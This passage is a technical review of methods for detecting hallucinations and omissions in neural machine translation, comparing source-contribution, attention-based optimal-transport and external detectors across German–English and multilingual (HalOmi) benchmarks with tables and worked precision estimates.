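The other symptom, which Xu and colleagues call staticity, is that the distribution hardly changes from one output token to the next. They cut the output into segments of *k* tokens, average the source contributions within each segment, and compare neighbouring segments by cosine similarity. If $\mathbf{r}_m$ is the average vector for segment *m* and there are *M* segments, the score is

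$$s_k=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\cos(\mathbf{r}_m,\mathbf{r}_{m+1})$$

Suppose *Zimmer* and *sauber* contribute 0.5 and 0.1 to *room*, then 0.1 and 0.5 to *clean*. The cosine is 0.38 because the larger contribution has shifted from one source word to the other. If they contribute 0.5 and 0.1 to one word and 0.4 and 0.08 to the next, the cosine is 1, although the total has fallen from 0.60 to 0.48. Staticity therefore does not depend on the total source contribution. Comparing longer segments can help detect loops, since a model that repeats a two-token phrase may alternate between two contribution patterns, so that adjacent tokens differ but each pair of tokens matches the next.

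The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between hallucinations and normal translations. Repetitive hallucinations contain noticeably more repeated phrases than the source, which makes them similar to oscillatory hallucinations.

| Measure | Repetitive hallucinations | Other hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| High-contribution ratio | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| Staticity | +3.16 | +2.16 |

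All four differences are statistically significant. The difference in the first row is probably somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that made it largest. Staticity is the much stronger symptom, but whether it appears depends on the attribution method, since raw attention weights were *less* static in the non-repetitive hallucinations than in normal translations.

In the hallucinations, influence was concentrated at the beginning of the source sentence, while in normal translations it was higher towards the end. The concentration at the beginning also appeared when misspellings and capital letters were introduced at random positions, so an odd token at the start cannot be the only cause. The end-of-sentence token accounted for 10.8% of the source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in normal translations. Earlier researchers had suspected this token because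 of its large attention weights.

How concentrated the source contributions are may again depend on how the researchers provoked the error. When Voita and colleagues used random prefixes, source contributions had high entropy, meaning that many source tokens shared the influence. They measured this separately at each step, whereas Xu and colleagues averaged over the steps first, but the results are still opposite.

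### Detecting natural hallucinations

Patterns in provoked hallucinations may not carry over to natural ones, so Xu and colleagues trained a detector on provoked hallucinations and tested it on natural ones. The detector is a neural network with fewer than 400 parameters. Its inputs are the staticity scores for several segment lengths and the normalised contributions of the first and last few source tokens. It does not use the total source contribution, so its success or failure is not evidence for or against the low source contribution hypothesis. About 1,000 examples, half of them hallucinations provoked by perturbing the source, were enough to train it.

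For the test, they translated talks from English into Chinese and European Union legislation from German into English, both unlike the models' training data. They selected mostly translations with low scores on automatic quality measures, plus some at random. Three bilingual annotators labelled each translation. Translations with large segments unrelated to the source counted as detached hallucinations, whether fully or strongly detached, and those with only a few unfaithful phrases counted as non-hallucinations. Of the 408 Chinese translations, 111 were detached hallucinations, as were 189 of the 423 English ones.

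The baselines included COMET-QE, the translation model's own probability score, and a check for repeated phrases. LASER and LaBSE both compare sentence embeddings. Xu and colleagues trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on about 300,000 artificial examples. F1 combines precision and recall into one number.

| Detector | German–English F1 | German–English AUROC | English–Chinese F1 | English–Chinese AUROC |
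|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Same inputs from attention weights | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Model's probability score | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Repeated phrases | 0.54 | – | 0.67 | – |
| COMET-QE | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| LASER | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| XLM-R | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The detector based on relevance propagation was the only one that did well on both language pairs. XLM-R was about as good on Chinese but worse than guessing on German legislation, which differed more from the news text it was trained on. Replacing attention weights with relevance raised AUROC by 0.21 and 0.28, so the extra computation was worthwhile here.

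The model's probability score did surprisingly badly. Xu and colleagues found that it could be low for a faithful translation with rare words and high for a hallucination made of common words. The choice of test sentences may also have hurt the baselines, because selecting translations with low COMET or LASER scores brings in poor translations that are not hallucinations, which are the hardest to tell apart from hallucinations using quality measures.

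Most of the detector's success came from staticity. Without it, AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.77 for German–English and from 0.97 to 0.80 for English–Chinese. Removing the contributions of individual source tokens changed AUROC by at most about 0.01, but lowered F1 for German–English from 0.81 to 0.74.

False alarms were most common for incomprehensible translations whose phrases still corresponded to the source, then for incomplete translations. The detector also missed some hallucinations where the model seems to have failed on a long stretch of rare words. For example, the translation of one German clause about goods sent for exhibition ended with "YOU WILL BE EXCLUSIVE". The model may have moved through the source normally but translated it badly, which would leave no static pattern to find.

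Hallucinations made up 27% and 45% of these test sets, far more than in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on 10,000 English news sentences, which were closer to the training data. Of the 20 translations each detector ranked as most suspicious, nine were hallucinations for both relevance propagation and XLM-R, and seven for LASER. They also set each detector to flag 1% of the translations and required two detectors to agree. Precision rose to 89% for relevance propagation with LASER, which agreed on only about nine sentences, and to 83% for relevance propagation with XLM-R, which agreed on about 12. These numbers are very small, and because nobody labelled the other translations, the test does not show how many hallucinations the detectors missed.

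## Tests on natural hallucinations in one German–English model

Source contribution fell when researchers provoked hallucinations through the target prefix and rose when they provoked them through the source. The annotated collection of Guerreiro and colleagues, which supplied the taxonomy in the first section, offers a cleaner test because the model's hallucinations were unprovoked and occurred on unaltered sentences similar to its training data.

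### The German–English collection

The model is a base Transformer with about 77 million parameters. Guerreiro and colleagues trained it on two thirds of a set of 5.8 million sentence pairs and kept the rest for analysis. After they removed pairs whose two sides matched badly, about 1.3 million German sentences remained. (Dale and colleagues put the pool at 1.8 million, which is probably the figure before this cleaning.)

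Nobody could read 1.3 million translations, so Guerreiro and colleagues used ten detectors to choose candidates. Three of these measure translation quality: COMET and chrF2, which need a human reference, and COMET-QE, which does not. The other seven measure possible signs of hallucination:

- Seq-Logprob
- how much the translation differs from ten alternatives that the same model produces with some of its neurons randomly disabled
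- the share of cross-attention on the source's end-of-sentence token
- the share of source tokens that receive little attention (less than 0.2 in total)
- repeated phrases
- identical translations of different source sentences
- the share of words that a separately trained model labels as hallucinated

For each detector, the researchers selected the 250 translations with the worst scores, then sampled 250 more from the worst 0.4%, or about 5,000 translations. The lists overlapped, leaving 3,415 translations in total.

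Although these translations were selected as suspicious, 60% of them were correct. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations (9%) and 1,044 less severe errors. Other papers report slightly different numbers from the same labels, partly because a translation can have more than one label. For example, the published counts of fully detached hallucinations are 118 and 129.

Guerreiro and colleagues found only 44 different translations among these fully detached cases. The model translated both the sentence about rooms and windows and one about mobile phones that can do everything except the laundry and the vacuuming as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Only four of the 44 were exact copies of reference translations in the training data, but the translations contained long stretches of text that were common there. A detector that does well on fully detached cases may therefore only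 be recognising a few dozen stock phrases from one model.

Seq-Logprob was the best of the detectors that need no reference and did about as well as COMET. COMET-QE found less than half as many hallucinations as COMET, although the two were similar at finding lesser errors. The check for repeated phrases raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the oscillatory hallucinations. Almost all the translations with the most attention on the end-of-sentence token were correct. This fits Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that models often attend to that token when the next word is easy to guess.

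### Source contribution against log-probability

Dale and colleagues tested ALTI+, which was not one of the ten detectors, on the same 3,415 translations, using the average source contribution as the score. They also tried XNLI, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its score is the probability that the translation follows from the source, multiplied by the probability that the source follows from the translation. The table gives AUROC and precision at 90% recall, which are the same in their 2022 preprint and the version published in 2023.

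| Detector | All hallucinations: AUROC | Precision | Fully detached: AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| ALTI+ | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| LASER | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |
| COMET (needs a reference) | 0.834 | 19.2% | 0.877 | 12.6% |

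Source contribution detects fully detached hallucinations very well. Its precision is more than twice that of Seq-Logprob and close to that of LaBSE, which needs a second large model. The method also does much better than COMET, even though COMET compares the translation with a correct one.

In nearly 99% of pairs, a randomly chosen fully detached hallucination had a lower source contribution than a randomly chosen other translation. This is the best evidence so far for the hypothesis that hallucinations have low source contributions.

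However, the stock phrases themselves might explain the low source contribution, since a correct translation made of equally familiar phrases might also have a low source contribution. To tell whether the cause is detachment from the source or familiar phrasing, researchers would have to compare these hallucinations with correct translations that are just as predictable.

For hallucinations of all types, ALTI+ has no clear advantage over Seq-Logprob. Its AUROC is 0.019 higher, but with 323 hallucinations, the usual approximation gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.014. Its precision is 12.5%, which is slightly lower than Seq-Logprob's and barely better than the 9.5% that flagging the entire collection would give.

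The comparison may somewhat favour ALTI+. Guerreiro and colleagues deliberately included translations with poor Seq-Logprob scores, so the collection contains many of that detector's false alarms. They did not select translations for low source contribution. Good translations that only ALTI+ would flag are therefore probably underrepresented, as are those that only LaBSE or XNLI would flag.

### Why the type of hallucination matters

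*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) breaks the results down by type of hallucination. The table gives AUROC, with the false-alarm rate at 90% recall in brackets. The false-alarm rate is the share of other translations that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 90% of the hallucinations, and random flagging would give 90%.

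| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.956 (5%) | 0.802 (65%) | 0.711 (73%) | 0.834 (59%) |
| ALTI+ | 0.982 (2%) | 0.738 (89%) | 0.714 (77%) | 0.843 (66%) |
| CometKiwi | 0.878 (34%) | 0.818 (43%) | 0.930 (24%) | 0.870 (54%) |
| LaBSE | 0.989 (1%) | 0.897 (29%) | 0.846 (50%) | 0.917 (27%) |

ALTI+ is better than Seq-Logprob at detecting fully detached hallucinations but worse at detecting strongly detached ones, so the two methods perform similarly overall. To catch 90% of the strongly detached hallucinations, ALTI+ has to flag 89% of the other translations, which is no better than flagging at random. Its AUROC for this type is still 0.738, so it detects some of them easily, probably those that are mostly hallucinated.

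Because the score is an average, it may also miss mild repetitions. Many oscillatory hallucinations in this collection are mild, such as "Everywhere flexible and unmistakable in design and design." ALTI+ should detect severe loops more easily, but the published scores do not separate mild cases from severe ones.

CometKiwi has almost the opposite strengths. It is the best detector in the table for oscillatory hallucinations and the worst for fully detached ones. It does much better overall than the older COMET-QE, probably because its training data included hallucinated translations.

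### A detector built on raw cross-attention

In the same study, Guerreiro and colleagues propose an internal detector that needs less computation and uses only cross-attention weights. They average the weights over the heads of the last decoder layer and then over all output tokens to get each source token's share of the total attention. They expect these shares to look unusual in a hallucination, and they measure how unusual with optimal transport, which calculates the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if each were a set of piles of earth.

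Here are three invented distributions for our German sentence:

| | *Das* | *Zimmer* | *war* | *sauber* | End of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Good translation | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Even spread | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

To turn the hallucination's row into an even spread, we have to move 0.60 from the end-of-sentence token, giving 0.15 to each of the others. If every move costs the same regardless of distance, the total cost is 0.60. For the good translation it is 0.20. With this cost rule, the answer is always half the sum of the absolute differences:

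$$W(\pi,u)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j-\frac{1}{n}\right|$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the attention share of source token *j*, *u* is the uniform distribution and *n* is the number of source tokens. Guerreiro and colleagues call this score Wass-to-Unif, after the Wasserstein distance. It is high when a few tokens receive most of the attention.

Good translations don't spread their attention evenly either, so a second score, Wass-to-Data, compares each translation with good ones. It also charges for distance. Turning the hallucination's row into the good translation's row means moving 0.05 by four places, 0.15 by three, 0.05 by two and 0.15 by one:

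$$0.05\times4+0.15\times3+0.05\times2+0.15\times1=0.90$$

Guerreiro and colleagues used as references the 250,000 translations with the highest COMET scores in the data they had kept for analysis. They compared each new translation with up to 1,000 references within 10% of its length, and averaged the four smallest distances to get its score. A translation that resembles even a few good ones therefore gets a low score.

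Wass-Combo uses the Wass-to-Unif score if that score is higher than 99.9% of the scores for good translations, and the Wass-to-Data score otherwise. The table again gives AUROC and false-alarm rates.

| Score | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wass-to-Unif | 0.964 (3%) | 0.722 (88%) | 0.698 (79%) | 0.804 (72%) |
| Wass-to-Data | 0.882 (37%) | 0.776 (64%) | 0.878 (40%) | 0.842 (48%) |
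| Wass-Combo | 0.966 (4%) | 0.789 (65%) | 0.857 (41%) | 0.872 (48%) |

Wass-Combo is better overall than ALTI+ or Seq-Logprob, mainly because it finds more oscillatory hallucinations. Part of this advantage comes from the length filter. A loop can make a translation far too long for its source, so the filter causes the method to compare it with good translations of much longer sentences. Without the filter, the AUROC of Wass-to-Data falls from 0.842 to 0.807.

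For fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ is still slightly better (0.982 against 0.966). Measuring contributions instead of attention weights therefore improves detection only slightly in the cases where source contribution works best, and it requires more computation. On an ordinary processor, Wass-to-Unif takes less than half a second for all 3,415 translations and Wass-to-Data takes a little over four minutes, not counting the translation itself.

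Wass-Combo misses outputs that copy the source, because attention during copying moves along the sentence as it does in a normal translation. It also misses mild repetitions. The check for repeated phrases also missed more than 90% of the oscillatory hallucinations that Wass-Combo missed, so combining the two would recover few of them.

Other combinations work better. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) combines six detectors on the same collection: Seq-Logprob, ALTI+, Wass-Combo, COMET-QE, CometKiwi and LaBSE. The method rescales each detector's score using that detector's lowest and highest scores on a reference set, multiplies the original score by the rescaled one, and adds up the results. It needs no labelled hallucinations, and using more than about 1,000 reference translations improves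 it little.

| Detectors combined | AUROC | False alarms at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE alone | 0.917 | 27% |
| Internal detectors | 0.891 | 43% |
| External detectors | 0.933 | 21% |
| All six | 0.941 | 17% |

The internal detectors combined still do worse than LaBSE alone. Adding them to the external detectors reduces false alarms from 21% to 17%, so they provide some information that the external models lack. The gain is modest, but getting the internal scores takes less computation than running another model.

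### Attention layer by layer

Wass-Combo uses only the last decoder layer. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, examined all six layers of the same model. They measured how far the attention was from an even spread at each step, and they call the average concentration.

Mean concentration was higher in hallucinations (0.296) than in the translations counted as correct (0.249). This agrees with the idea behind Wass-to-Unif but contradicts the paper's background section, which describes low concentration as the sign of a hallucination.

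Attention also moved less during a hallucination. The average distance between one step's attention and the next was 0.082, compared with 0.124 in correct translations. In normal translation, attention shifted quickly between source positions for roughly the first quarter of the output and then settled. Hallucinations lacked this early phase, so it might be possible to flag some of them before the model finishes the output, but Onyshchuk and colleagues did not test this.

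This resembles the staticity that Xu and colleagues found in provoked hallucinations. They needed relevance propagation to see it in non-repetitive hallucinations, but in this German–English model raw attention is enough to reveal it, at least for fully detached cases.

The best score for those cases uses a still simpler property, the source token with the highest attention at each step. For each layer, Onyshchuk and colleagues calculate

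$$H=-\sum_j \hat p_j\log \hat p_j$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the fraction of steps at which source token *j* has the highest attention. If the same token is at the top at every step, *H* is zero. If four tokens take equal turns, it is log 4, or about 1.39. Routing consistency is the average of *H* over the layers with the sign reversed, so the highest possible value is zero.

Fully detached hallucinations had values near zero in every layer, meaning the model attended mainly to the same source token throughout the translation. In the third layer, correct translations averaged −1.77, which is the value expected if attention were spread equally over about six tokens.

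The table gives AUROC for each type. The last row is Onyshchuk and colleagues' own version of Wass-to-Data.

| Score | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, all layers | 0.937 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
| Concentration, last layer | 0.750 | 0.461 | 0.374 |
| Routing consistency, all layers | 0.957 | 0.672 | 0.508 |
| Routing consistency, last layer | 0.881 | 0.572 | 0.414 |
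| Distance to good translations | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.790 |

Routing consistency therefore detects fully detached hallucinations well but is useless for detecting repetitions. When a model repeats itself, its attention may still move between several source tokens, so it can look normal by this measure.

In the last layer, attention concentration does worse than chance at detecting strongly detached hallucinations and repetitions. Attention there is highly concentrated even in good translations. The second to fifth layers work much better for fully detached hallucinations, each with an AUROC above 0.93, while the first layer is close to chance at 0.584.

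Guerreiro and colleagues nevertheless got 0.964 for fully detached hallucinations from the last layer alone. The order of averaging probably explains much of the difference. If a model attends only to *Zimmer* while writing *room* and only to *sauber* while writing *clean*, its attention is fully concentrated at each step but evenly spread when averaged over both steps. Guerreiro and colleagues average first, so a good translation like this gets a low score. Onyshchuk and colleagues score each step first, so the same translation looks as concentrated as a hallucination that attends to one token throughout.

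The distance measure increases with how far attention has to move, so attention fixed on the last token of a long sentence scores about twice as high as attention fixed on a token in the middle. Some of the extra concentration measured in hallucinations could therefore reflect where the attention falls rather than how concentrated it is.

For comparison, they count 2,882 translations as correct because none of five specific error labels applies. Guerreiro and colleagues count only 2,048 correct translations in the collection, so the averages for "correct" translations probably include about 800 with other errors. This is unlikely to change the result for fully detached hallucinations, where the gap is very large.

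### False alarms when hallucinations are rare

The precision of 67.4% applies to a collection in which about one translation in 26 is a fully detached hallucination. To estimate precision elsewhere, we first need the false-alarm rate on this collection.

If there are 129 fully detached hallucinations, 90% recall means catching about 116. With a precision of 67.4%, the detector has to flag 172 translations to do this, 56 of them wrongly. The collection has 3,286 other translations, so the false-alarm rate is

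$$\frac{56}{3286}\approx1.7\%$$

Now suppose a service translates a million sentences and one in 1,000 is a fully detached hallucination. The detector catches 900 of the 1,000, but it also flags 1.7% of the other 999,000, or about 17,000. Precision is then

$$\frac{900}{900+17{,}000}\approx5\%$$

Reviewers would have to read about 20 flagged translations to find one hallucination. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flagged translations to be hallucinations.

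The next table repeats the calculation for three detectors, once with the rates implied by Dale and colleagues' precision figures and once with the rates Guerreiro and colleagues measured directly.

| Detector | False alarms, from Dale and colleagues | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | False alarms, from Guerreiro and colleagues | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 7.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
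| ALTI+ | 1.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| LaBSE | 1.5% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 14.8% |

The two studies used the same translations but may have counted the fully detached cases differently. With so few cases, moving the threshold past several translations can change the false-alarm rate considerably. ALTI+ has a false-alarm rate of 4 to 5% in both studies. LaBSE is about as good as ALTI+ in one study and nearly four times as precise in the other, so the collection is too small to support the claim that they are equally good.

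A rate of one in 1,000 may also be too high for a model like this one. The ten detectors found 129 fully detached hallucinations in 1.3 million translations, or about one in 10,000, although there may be more among the translations that nobody read. At one in 10,000, the precision of ALTI+ would be about 0.5%.

These estimates could be too pessimistic, because they apply the false-alarm rate from this collection of suspicious translations to ordinary text. Ordinary translations should mostly have better scores, so their false-alarm rate may be well below 1.7%. On the other hand, the pool may contain good translations, such as sentences made of stock phrases, that have a low source contribution but that none of the ten detectors flagged.

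Existing data are enough to check the 1.7% false-alarm rate. Himmi and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled translations from the same source to rescale their scores, including those from ALTI+. If the rate is right, about 1,700 of these translations should fall below the ALTI+ threshold that catches 90% of the fully detached hallucinations. If only 100 do, the rate is at most 0.1%, and precision would be close to 50% when one translation in 1,000 is a hallucination.

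## Tests across many languages

The German–English results come from one model translating in one direction. A multilingual model shares its parameters between languages with very different amounts of training data, so a detector that works for German may fail for Yoruba.

### Source contribution in M2M

Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI+ to the 418-million-parameter version of M2M, which translates between any two of 100 languages. They compared English-French and English-Spanish, for which over 100 million sentence pairs exist, with English-Zulu and English-Xhosa, for which fewer than a million exist. The source contribution was much lower when M2M translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than when it translated from those languages into English.

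Their explanation for this is untested, and they say it needs further research. In their earlier experiment, an unknown token in the target prefix made a German–English model ignore the source. They suggest that words of a low-resource language may disturb the decoder in the same way, which would leave M2M close to hallucinating whenever it writes Zulu.

The lower average could come from tokenisation rather than hallucination. Zulu and Xhosa have long words with many prefixes and suffixes, which a tokeniser probably cuts into more pieces than English words. The pieces that complete a word tend to have a low source contribution even when the word is correct. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare good Zulu translations with hallucinated ones.

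M2M does hallucinate more in such languages. Guerreiro and colleagues also found in their study of multilingual models that detached hallucinations were more common and oscillatory ones less common there than in other directions. This fits the ALTI+ measurement, but the comparison is between whole languages, so it cannot show that the translations with the lowest source contributions are the hallucinated ones.

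### The HalOmi collection

HalOmi provides labels for individual translations. Dale and colleagues used the 600-million-parameter NLLB model, the smallest in its family, and chose 18 directions:

- English to and from Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish (high-resource)
- English to and from Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba (low-resource)
- Spanish to and from Yoruba (zero-shot, meaning that the training data had no sentence pairs for these two languages)

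The source sentences came from FLORES-200, a standard test collection, and from comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Eight scores, including Seq-Logprob, ALTI+, LaBSE and COMET-QE, helped pick suspicious translations. Professional translators then labelled 144 to 197 translations per direction, 2,865 in total. About a quarter of these (747) are a random sample, and the rest were chosen by methods that favoured bad scores.

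HalOmi's labels have four levels: no hallucination, word-level (one or two words), partial (at least three words) and full (everything except perhaps one or two words). Its version of AUROC measures how often the detector ranks the worse of two differently labelled translations as more suspicious.

A detector gains little on this measure by finding only full hallucinations. If 100 translations include five of each kind of hallucination, a detector that always puts the full hallucinations first but orders the other 95 translations at random would score only 0.68. In the German–English tests, ALTI+ clearly outperformed Seq-Logprob only on full detachment, so HalOmi's measure is less favourable to ALTI+.

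Low-resource directions had more hallucinations than high-resource ones. Dale and colleagues also noticed that NLLB hallucinated more when translating from English for low-resource languages, and more when translating into English for high-resource ones. The low-resource pattern resembles the M2M result, but the choice of text may have produced it. For Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, Dale and colleagues included comments when translating from English, but used only the cleaner FLORES sentences when translating into English. For most high-resource languages, the translations into English include more of the worst-scoring comments than the translations from English.

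### Results for whole sentences

*OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) gives hallucination scores for each translation direction, and the table shows the averages of these scores. BLASER-QE is a quality estimator that uses multilingual sentence embeddings, and OTTAWA is the paper's own detector. The attention detector is the optimal-transport method Wass-Combo.

| Detector | High-resource | Low-resource | Spanish–Yoruba | All 18 |
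|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| ALTI+ | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Attention detector | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| LaBSE | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| BLASER-QE | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| OTTAWA | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Seq-Logprob was the most reliable internal detector overall. It beat ALTI+ in nine of the ten high-resource directions, including German to English (0.90 against 0.80), where ALTI+ had been slightly ahead in tests with a different model. Much of the average gap comes from English–Russian, where ALTI+ scored 0.36, well below chance. Without that direction, the high-resource averages are 0.88 for Seq-Logprob and 0.83 for ALTI+.

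In the other eight directions, ALTI+ did better in five and Seq-Logprob in three. ALTI+ averaged 0.70 across the eight and Seq-Logprob 0.68, a difference too small to show which is better.

LaBSE scored 23 points lower on low-resource languages than on high-resource ones, and XNLI fell almost to chance. Dale and colleagues attribute these drops to a lack of training data in low-resource languages and recommend internal methods for those languages. But Seq-Logprob, an internal method, lost 18 points, and BLASER-QE, an external method, had the best low-resource average by eight points. BLASER-QE's developers tuned it on about 123,000 human-rated translations in 62 language pairs.

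The kind of text explains little of the decline. Seq-Logprob still averaged only 0.71 in the three low-resource directions that included comments, as the high-resource ones did.

Himmi and colleagues pooled the ten high-resource directions and treated all degrees of hallucination alike. Seq-Logprob had an AUROC of 0.867 and, at 90% recall, wrongly flagged 29% of the translations without hallucinations. ALTI+ had an AUROC of 0.823 and wrongly flagged 58% at the same recall. Combining these two with the attention detector raised the AUROC to 0.899, slightly better than LaBSE alone (0.888), whereas on the German–English collection the combined internal detectors did worse than LaBSE. Himmi and colleagues report over 3,000 sentences for these ten directions, about twice as many as HalOmi's 1,537 natural translations. They may have included translations that Dale and colleagues produced with a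 perturbed model, in which case their figures also cover artificial hallucinations.

### Partial hallucinations and short sentences

Dale and colleagues publish some English–Spanish examples with their scores:

| Source and translation | Label | Seq-Logprob | ALTI+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remark about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia, translated correctly | None | −0.74 | 0.64 |
| "Kemet.", copied unchanged | None | −2.76 | 0.69 |
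| "Speaker of the House", translated with *de Representantes* added | Hallucination | −0.39 | 0.64 |
| "Bye,", translated with *amigo* ("friend") added | Hallucination | −2.58 | 0.58 |
| "Oh", translated as "Why don't you do it?" | Hallucination | −2.18 | 0.37 |
| A date and time, translated as a sentence about a social security bill | Hallucination | −2.40 | 0.23 |

ALTI+ gives the lowest scores to the last two translations, which are unrelated to their sources. Seq-Logprob rates the copied name *Kemet* as the most suspicious of the six, probably because it is a rare word in a very short sentence. Because Dale and colleagues picked the examples by hand, the examples show possible errors but not how often they occur.

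Both detectors miss the added *de Representantes*. The sentence is long, and two extra words hardly change its averages. A Spanish translator could also reasonably have written the full name of the House of Representatives. Dale and colleagues concede that their severity levels are based on word counts, not on how much the meaning changes.

Newer scores have the same difficulty. *M^2PO* (2025), a study of training language models to translate, tested two quality estimators and a language model's log-probability on HalOmi. It calls the range of intermediate coverage scores (30 to 80), where partial errors are common, a "Zone of Uncertainty".

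### Why the attention detector failed

Wass-Combo had the best overall AUROC of the internal detectors on the German–English collection, but it did little better than guessing on HalOmi. Dale and colleagues had to write their own version of it because the original researchers had not released their code. Their version came within about two points of the published German–English results, so a programming mistake is unlikely to explain the poor result on HalOmi.

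They found that about 75% of the attention in most heads went to the end-of-sentence token, whose encoder vector was about a tenth as large as the others. Attention concentrated on one token is normal in NLLB, though it would look abnormal in the German–English model. Removing this token and rescaling the remaining weights raised the simplest score, Wass-to-Unif, only from 0.49 to 0.55.

Translation settings may also have mattered. Dale and colleagues prevented NLLB from repeating any sequence of four tokens, which blocks most of the loops that Wass-Combo was good at finding. That can't be the full explanation, because Wass-to-Unif had detected fully detached hallucinations very well in the German–English model.

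Dale and colleagues suggest that earlier studies reached different conclusions because each used a single language pair, but the optimal-transport study by Guerreiro and colleagues tested several, including Romanian–English and Nepali–English. Their detectors also outperformed other internal detectors on these two pairs, most clearly on Nepali–English, where almost all the hallucinations were oscillatory. The choice of model and the type of hallucination may therefore matter as much as the language.

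### Omissions

For omissions, Dale and colleagues removed all translations with hallucinations and tested the detectors on the rest. Huang and colleagues again report the averages:

| Detector | High-resource | Low-resource | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| ALTI+ | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| ALTIᵀ | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Attention detector | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| LaBSE | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
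| BLASER-QE | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| OTTAWA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The average source contribution does not help detect omissions, because the words that remain in the translation can draw on the source as usual. ALTIᵀ, which averages over source tokens, works much better and was the best detector of omissions in Dale and colleagues' own comparison. In one example, NLLB translated "However, the discovery of his tomb in 1922 made him a celebrity" but left out the longer sentence that followed. The translation scored a normal 0.56 on ALTI+ but only 0.29 on ALTIᵀ.

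Some of this success may come from translation length. ALTIᵀ falls when a translation is short for its source, and Huang and colleagues observe that many of HalOmi's omissions are translations that stopped too early. Dale and colleagues do not include the length ratio among their detectors, so it is uncertain how much the token contributions add beyond length.

OTTAWA, which has no access to the translation model, does slightly better. It matches each word of the translation with source words that have similar LaBSE vectors, or with an artificial "null" word at a typical distance from all of them. If a model translated *Das Zimmer war sauber* as *The room was upstairs*, *upstairs* should match the null word because no source word is close enough. Ordinary alignment programs often force a match, such as *cat* with *dog*, and so miss hallucinations. Unmatched words in the translation indicate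 a hallucination, and unmatched source words indicate an omission. LaBSE's similarity score cannot distinguish the two because it is low for both. OTTAWA still depends on good word vectors, and its average for hallucinations in low-resource languages is only 0.67.

### Results for individual words

Dale and colleagues also asked detectors to find the hallucinated words themselves. Here ALTI+ beat log-probability, the reverse of the result for whole sentences. Huang and colleagues give the AUROC of the best version of each score:

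| Score | Hallucinations, high-resource | Hallucinations, low-resource | Hallucinations, all | Omissions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ALTI+ | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| OTTAWA | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

To detect omissions, Dale and colleagues compute the scores in reverse, with the translation as input and the source as output. They describe token contributions as better for omissions too, but the rounded averages are equal.

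The reversal probably occurs partly because a word score does not dilute a few hallucinated words among many correct ones. The counting method may also favour ALTI+. A full hallucination of 15 words counts as 15 examples in the word test but as one in the sentence test, so the word test gives more weight to the severe cases that ALTI+ detects most easily.

The two scores make different mistakes. Log-probability tends to flag the beginnings of words and sentences, where the model has many plausible options, while ALTI+ tends to flag the ends of words. A logistic regression that combined the scores detected both hallucinations and omissions noticeably better than either score alone.

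One of the inputs to this combination was contrastive log-probability, which compares the model's prediction with the one it would make from an empty source sentence:

$$\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},\varnothing)$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty source. The invented probabilities below show how it differs from the standard score.

| Word | Probability with source | Probability without source | Log-probability | Contrastive log-probability |
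|---|---|---|---|---|
| *clean* after *The room was* | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| *gentlemen* after *ladies and* | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| *upstairs* after *The room was* | 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.00 |

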